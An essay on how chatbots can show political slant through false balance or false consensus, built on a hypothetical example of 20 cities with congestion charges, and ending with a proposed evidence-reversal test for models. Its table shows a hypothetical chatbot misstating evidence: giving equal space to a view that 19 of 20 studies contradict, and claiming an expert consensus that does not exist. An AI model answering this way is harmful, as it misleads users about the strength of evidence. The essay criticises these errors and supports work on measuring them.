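Any attempt to reduce slant can go wrong in two opposite ways. Suppose 20 cities have introduced a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre, and good studies have measured its effects in each city. Left-wing parties support the charge and right-wing parties oppose it. A chatbot answers two questions about the charge.

| Question | Result in the 20 cities | Chatbot's answer |
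|---|---|---|
| Does the charge reduce traffic? | Traffic fell in 19 | Half the space for supporters, who say it does, and half for opponents, who say it doesn't |
| Does it hurt shops? | Sales fell in 9 | "Experts agree that shops do not suffer" |

The first answer is false balance. A reader who takes equal space to mean equal evidence will think the next city has a 50% chance of seeing less traffic, when the record suggests about 95%. That mistake helps the right, even if the chatbot quotes both sides correctly.

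The second answer claims a false consensus. A reader who trusts it might put the chance that shops will be fine at 95%, when sales held up in only 11 of 20 cities (55%). This error helps the left and is nearly as large. It could easily arise from a real consensus. If transport experts had issued a joint statement that the charge reduces traffic, a careless summary might say they also agreed that shops would be fine.

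The BBC made one of these errors in its interview with Lord Lawson, and Wikipedia, by Sanger's account, made the other in its early treatment of the laboratory-leak theory. Training a model to avoid only one error may push it towards the other.

Researchers have proposed several ways to tell the two errors apart. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* defines both in its guide for judges. False balance is presenting "a consensus view and a fringe view as equally valid", and false consensus is presenting a partisan view as widely accepted without evidence that it is. These are good definitions, but applying them requires knowing how strong the agreement is. The judges in that experiment had no studies to consult, so they relied on what they had learned in training.

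A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an online discussion of the first version of that document, suggests that models separate empirical claims from value judgements instead of presenting two sides. That would help someone who asks whether their city should introduce the charge, because the chatbot could explain that the answer depends on how much they value quiet streets. The separation doesn't help with either question in the table, since both are about facts.

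The executive order's rule is to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Following this rule would correct the answer about shops. But the traffic results from one of the 20 cities contradict those from the other 19, so a chatbot could cite the same rule to justify its false balance on traffic. Wikipedia's policy of proportional coverage handles traffic better, but it can fail when the sources are out of date.

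In this example, the chatbot could report that traffic fell in 19 of the 20 cities and that shops lost sales in nine, without having to decide whether to call either question settled. Real evidence is usually harder to summarize, because studies differ in quality and a simple count can mislead. The one city where traffic rose, for instance, might have opened a new bridge that year. Even so, a chatbot that says "experts agree" should at least be able to name the experts and the exact claim they agree on.

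Researchers could use the same example to test balance and accuracy together. They would give a model the 20 studies and ask about traffic, then repeat the question with the results reversed, so that traffic fell in only one city. A model that follows the evidence would change its answer, whichever party that helped. A model that always balances the two sides would give each half the space both times, and one with a strong slant would favor the same party both times.
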